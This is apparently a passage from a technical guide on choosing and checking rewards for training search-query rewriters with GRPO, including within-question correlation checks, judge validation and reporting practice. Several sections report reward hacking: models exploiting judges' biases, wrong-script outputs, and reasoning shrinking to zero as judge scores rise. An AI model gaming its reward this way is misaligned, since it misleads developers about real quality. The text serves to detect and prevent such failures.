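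Switching to an answer judge that needs less compute is probably safer than scoring an earlier step in the pipeline. A retrieval score doesn't measure how the answering model uses the passages, and BLEU measures neither that nor the search results.

The remaining measures can serve in one of four roles:

| Role | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start | The untrained model seldom produces a usable rewrite | Example rewrites that teach a valid search format |
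| Added reward | End-task scores often tie, and the proxy correctly orders rewrites of the same question | A graded score for the rank of the right passage |
| Constraint | The property matters even though the end-task reward ignores it | Keeping names and numbers |
| Diagnostic | All other cases | BLEU, query clarity, length |

Using proxy metrics only as diagnostics is a sensible default. Before adding one to the reward, a developer should test whether it gives higher scores to the rewrites that produce better end-task results.

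### A check within each question

The test uses the rewriter from the start of reinforcement learning. The developer samples several rewrites of each question, runs them through the full system, and records each rewrite's proxy score and end result. The important step is to calculate the correlation separately for each question before averaging.

Suppose the sample contains two rewrites of an easy question and two of a hard one. The last column gives the advantage GRPO would compute if the proxy were the reward.

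| Question | Rewrite | Proxy | End result | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.7 | +1 |
| Easy | B | 0.7 | 0.9 | −1 |
| Hard | C | 0.4 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Hard | D | 0.2 | 0.3 | −1 |

Across all four rewrites, the correlation between proxy and result is about +0.76, which looks encouraging. Within each question it is −1. (Two points always give +1 or −1 unless there is a tie, so a real check needs more rewrites per question.) The pooled figure is positive only because both scores are higher on the easy question. The covariance splits accordingly:

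$$\underbrace{0.065}_{\text{all rewrites}} = \underbrace{0.075}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{(-0.010)}_{\text{within questions}}$$

GRPO subtracts each group's mean proxy score, here 0.8 and 0.3, which removes the differences between questions. Rewrite C therefore gets the same advantage as rewrite A, although its proxy score is less than half as high. If training continues until the rewriter always produces A and C, the average proxy score rises from 0.55 to 0.65, but the average result falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Always producing B and D would raise the average result to 0.6. The covariance derivation implies that differences between questions also cancel on average in other policy-gradient methods, because a rewriter can change the rewrite but not the question.

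A correlation doesn't exist for a question whose rewrites all get the same result. A related quantity avoids this problem:

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i T_i = r\,\sigma_T$$

Here $A_i$ is the advantage computed from the proxy, $T_i$ is the end result, $r$ is their correlation within the question, and $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation of the end results. If all rewrites of a question have the same proxy score, $g$ is zero because there is no training signal. If they all have the same end result, $g$ is zero because there is nothing to gain. Averaged over questions, $g$ estimates how fast the first update would improve the end result if the rewriter could adjust each rewrite's probability separately. In the example, $g$ is −0.1.

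With eight rewrites of a single question and no real relationship, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.38. Averaging the correlation over 200 questions reduces this to about 0.03. A check with 500 questions and eight rewrites each takes 4,000 runs of the system, less than 1% of the 632,000 rewrites that Vanguard scored in training. Vanguard did part of this check by counting how often each reward differed within a group, but it didn't count how often each reward favoured the rewrite that led to the better answer.

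If a language model gives the scores, the randomness in its scoring needs measuring too. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports a test with 500 prompts, eight outputs per prompt and four rounds of scoring. The variance of an output's reward across rounds averaged 0.026 when the judge scored outputs one at a time, and 0.016 when it ranked the correct outputs for a prompt together. If this variance is close to the variance in reward among rewrites of one question, GRPO is mostly reinforcing noise.

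The check also shows how many groups tie, which affects how many training questions the developer needs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that training returned to each of the 30 prompts about 80 times, and that many groups had probably tied by then. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report how many groups tied.

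### Keeping a property that the reward ignores

Training can destroy a property that the reward doesn't measure. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an unreleased version of a model for Indian languages that was trained on a judge's scores. When the output should have been in English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source instead. The judge's input also excluded the model's hidden reasoning. When training rewarded the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score improved.

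A developer can protect a property in several ways, each with a cost:

| Method | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Adds a score for the property to the reward | The rewriter can trade a worse answer for a higher property score |
| Threshold | Withholds reward if the property falls below a set level | Gives no direction below the threshold and no reason to go above it |
| KL penalty | Keeps all output close to the reference model | Also preserves habits that hurt the result |
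| Mixed supervised loss | Keeps training on examples that have the property | Needs good examples and pulls the rewriter towards their other features |
| Separate readable output | Gives one text to the downstream system and another to people | Takes extra computation, and the two texts may disagree |

In a weighted sum $T + wQ$, the weight $w$ determines how much $T$ a rewriter can give up for a gain in $Q$. With $w = 0.2$, a rewriter increases its total reward by giving up 0.05 of answer F1 for an extra 0.3 on a readability score. Finding the right weight can take several training runs, although results aren't always sensitive to it. Across the three rubric weights in Vanguard's study, Recall@3 varied by only 0.38 points.

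Using different rewards for different questions can unexpectedly change each reward's share of the training data. In the Indian-language project, 70% of prompts used the judge's score and 30% used a right-or-wrong check. The training program discarded tied groups, which removed 35–49% of the right-or-wrong groups and none of the others. By my calculation, the right-or-wrong share of the remaining groups fell from 30% to between 18% and 22%. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports that this mixture failed too.

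A threshold can be gradual. Vanguard's penalty for dropping important words multiplied the retrieval score by

$$0.4 + 0.6\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{(\text{intent} + \text{entity})/2}{0.8}\right)$$

where "intent" is the share of the question's content words that the rewrite keeps, and "entity" is the share of its names, numbers and dates. A rewrite that keeps 80% of both gets the full score, one that keeps half of both gets 77.5% of it, and one that keeps nothing still gets 40%. This is cheap because it only compares words. For the same reason, it penalises a correct synonym and passes a rewrite that keeps every word but reverses their relationship.

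A stricter approach puts correctness first and uses quality only to rank equally correct outputs. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) reports that this raised average accuracy from 36.3% with ordinary GRPO to 38.0%. But ranking the equally correct outputs at random gave 37.5%, so the model that judged quality accounts for only 0.5 of the 1.7 points. The method does not protect against errors in the correctness score.

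The KL penalty and CONQRR's mixed loss suit properties that are hard to score but common in ordinary human text. Neither can guarantee a specific property, such as keeping every number.

Showing people a separate readable version of each query leaves the rewriter free to write strange queries. A fixed second model should write the readable version, because the rewriter's own version could drift like any other text that no reward measures. This is enough to show people roughly what the system searched for, but it doesn't work when a customer must approve the query, because the customer would be approving text that the search engine never receives.

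### Testing a cheap reward against people

Vanguard's researchers tested their rubric before training on it. They sampled about 100 question–rewrite pairs, including rewrites that copied or changed the question, and searches that found or missed the answer. Experts scored each pair 0, 1 or 2 according to whether the retrieved passages answered the question, and explained their scores. The researchers wrote the rubric from these explanations, then used the held-back scores to check that it separated good rewrites from weak ones and ranked them in the same order as the experts.

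This is a good safeguard that requires only 100 judgements, but the paper does not report the level of agreement. The explanations and labels also came from the same pairs, so the test was easier than one on new pairs would have been. The paper also does not report how many pairs shared a question, so the test may not show whether the rubric can rank rewrites of the same question.

The shopping site Taobao went further by training a second rewriter on human labels. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter that turns a long request, such as one for a linen blazer for a beach wedding within a price range, into several searches. A language model judges whether each product fits the request. The reward is the number of different relevant products found, divided by a fixed budget of 100 results.

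On 5,000 query–product pairs, the judge agreed with trained annotators about 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, fell from 0.91 for requests with one condition to 0.82 for those with four or more. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement-learning stage on 1,000 queries, using human labels as the reward. F1@20, which combines precision and recall over the first 20 products, was 0.82 with human labels and 0.81 with the judge. It was 0.72 without reinforcement learning, so the choice between the two rewards mattered much less than the training itself.

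Retraining is a stronger test than measuring agreement because it shows whether the judge's errors affect what the rewriter learns. Still, 1,000 queries may be too few for those errors to affect the rewriter. The judge also filters products in the finished system, so it could hide a difference between the two rewriters by removing irrelevant products that either one found. Wang and colleagues avoided one common mistake by having annotators label the test results independently of the judge.

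### Reward-model accuracy and the quality of the trained model

Few developers can afford to retrain with human labels, but they can instead choose the judge or reward model that agrees most often with people or with stronger models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this method is useful for ruling out poor judges but less reliable for choosing among decent ones. None of these tests involved training a query rewriter.

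The strongest evidence for the shortcut comes from *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark of judges for maths and engineering solutions. The judges' accuracy on it explained 93.7% of the variation in the final scores of 8-billion-parameter models trained with them, and 92.0% for 14-billion-parameter models.

A long training run with a weak judge can also undo some of the model's earlier gains. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with two judges, one that agreed with a panel of stronger models 76–82% of the time and one that agreed 92% of the time. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

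Among the 12 judges that Plesner and colleagues chose for training, agreement was a poorer guide to the trained model's score. They measured agreement by F1 between a judge's verdicts and those of three much more expensive models. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on hard medical questions. The model trained with Gemma 4 26B scored 0.34, the same as the model trained with the larger Gemma 4 31B, whose F1 was 0.83. The model trained with Qwen3 8B, which was judging outputs from a copy of itself, ended below its starting score. Very low agreement was still a warning sign, since the judge with an F1 of 0.54 gave poor results. Plesner and colleagues did not do controlled repeat runs, so small differences between judges may be chance.

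One reason for the mismatch is that their F1 counts all criteria equally across all questions, whereas GRPO uses weighted totals and compares only answers to the same question. In machine translation, *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often several reward models correctly ordered translations of the same text, then trained a translator with each. The last column gives a language model's ratings of translations from English into seven other languages.

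| Reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Rating after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | – | 65.7 |
| Reasons about each translation separately | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| Scores each translation separately, without reasoning | 62.1% | 64.9 |
| Compares the whole group | 64.4% | 83.9 |

The last two reward models differ by only 2.3 points in accuracy but by 19 points in the rating. Translators trained with either of the models that scored translations separately often wrote English when asked for another language. The accuracy test used outputs of existing translation systems, which presumably seldom made that mistake, so it couldn't measure whether a reward model would penalise it. Even a check within each question can miss a fault that is rare before training.

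*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of judges for robot training, describes the same problem and adds that researchers rarely report both agreement and the trained model's gain for the same judge. A developer can track agreement by repeating the check on new outputs, as *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) did for code by measuring its judges' accuracy, precision and recall throughout training.

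Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training must be slow if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the model being trained is likely to produce. The minimum time grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores for one prompt, averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum tenfold.

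To test this, they compressed the scores of a perfectly accurate reward model without changing their order. The compressed model trained a chatbot more slowly than reward models that ordered only 59–66% of the chatbot's own outputs correctly. After one pass through the data, improvement in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with the variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the chatbot's outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from a handful of reward models, including the compressed one. GRPO would undo a uniform compression by dividing by the standard deviation, so the result applies most directly to methods without that step.

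A reward model's accuracy matters more when it only selects among finished outputs than when it is used for training. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. When the researchers used 17 reward models for PPO training, the benchmark identified the weakest, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results. Some high-scoring models trained the chatbot poorly because they came from a different model family or had learned from different prompts. A benchmark is therefore a better guide for choosing a reward model to select outputs, like the one that picked among 20 answers in the *Jeopardy!* experiment, than for choosing one to train with.

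### What to report

A paper or internal evaluation should include at least the following:

- All measures at every saved checkpoint, including those outside the reward, such as length. Reporting only the last checkpoint hides an earlier peak, and reporting only the best one hides a later decline. The run also has to be long enough. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judging, cites an experiment with eight biases deliberately added to judges. Models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.
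- Results with the unaltered input. Uzan and colleagues tested their document rewriter on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With one OpenAI search model, the trained rewriter had an nDCG@5 of 16.70, against 15.45 for an untrained one. The gain of 1.25 points shrinks to 0.23 against the original documents, which scored 16.47.
- The top hypothesis, meaning the single rewrite the model ranks first, separately from the best of many. If the full system gets 20 attempts, the comparison system should get 20 as well.
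- At least one downstream system that played no part in training. Uzan and colleagues trained a rewriter of page images for a small Qwen search model and raised its nDCG@5 by 4.8 points over untrained rewriting. The same rewriter gained 1.4 points with a larger Qwen model and lost 1.1 with a small OpenAI one.
- New data, with separate results for different kinds of question. The Taobao system raised F1@20 from 0.79 to 0.86 for requests with one condition and from 0.32 to 0.70 for those with four or more. An average would hide that difference.
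- Human reading of both the rewrites and the final results, without knowledge of which system produced them. Automatic judges can share a mistaken idea of quality. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained with a strong judge and a fixed rubric. Judges without the rubric still preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

The measure used as the reward can't be the main evidence of success. When Yang and colleagues used BLEURT, a learned score of similarity to a human translation, as the reward, English-to-Chinese translations reached a BLEURT of 67.1 and a rating of 85.5 from a language model. With their group-comparing reward, BLEURT was lower, at 64.8, but the rating was higher, at 87.9. It is also worth repeating training runs when the claimed gain is only a point or two.

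### Reading the pattern of results

Together, these measures can point to a likely fault.

| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The training reward stays flat and most groups tie | The questions are too easy or too hard, or the reward is too coarse |
| The training reward rises, but human ratings of the results don't | The rewriter is exploiting the scoring rule |
| Retrieval improves, but answers don't | The answering model doesn't need the passages or can't use them |
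| Results improve with the training system and get worse with a similar one | The rewriter depends on one system |
| The best of 20 rewrites improves, but the top hypothesis doesn't | The rewrites have become more varied, and the gain depends on the selector |
| The top hypothesis improves, but the best of 20 gets worse | The rewriter has lost variety |
| The trained rewriter beats an untrained one but not the unaltered input | The untrained rewriter did harm, and training only repaired it |
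| BLEU and fluency fall, but human ratings of the answers rise, even with another system | Probably no fault, if nobody has to read the rewrites |

If retrieval improves but answers don't, the developer can also ask the answering model the same question twice, once with a passage known to contain the evidence and once with no passage. A wrong answer with the passage points to a problem in the answering model. If the model answers correctly without a passage, better retrieval could not have improved the answer to that question. If it answers correctly only with the passage, the rewriter may be finding passages that contain the answer's words but not the evidence.
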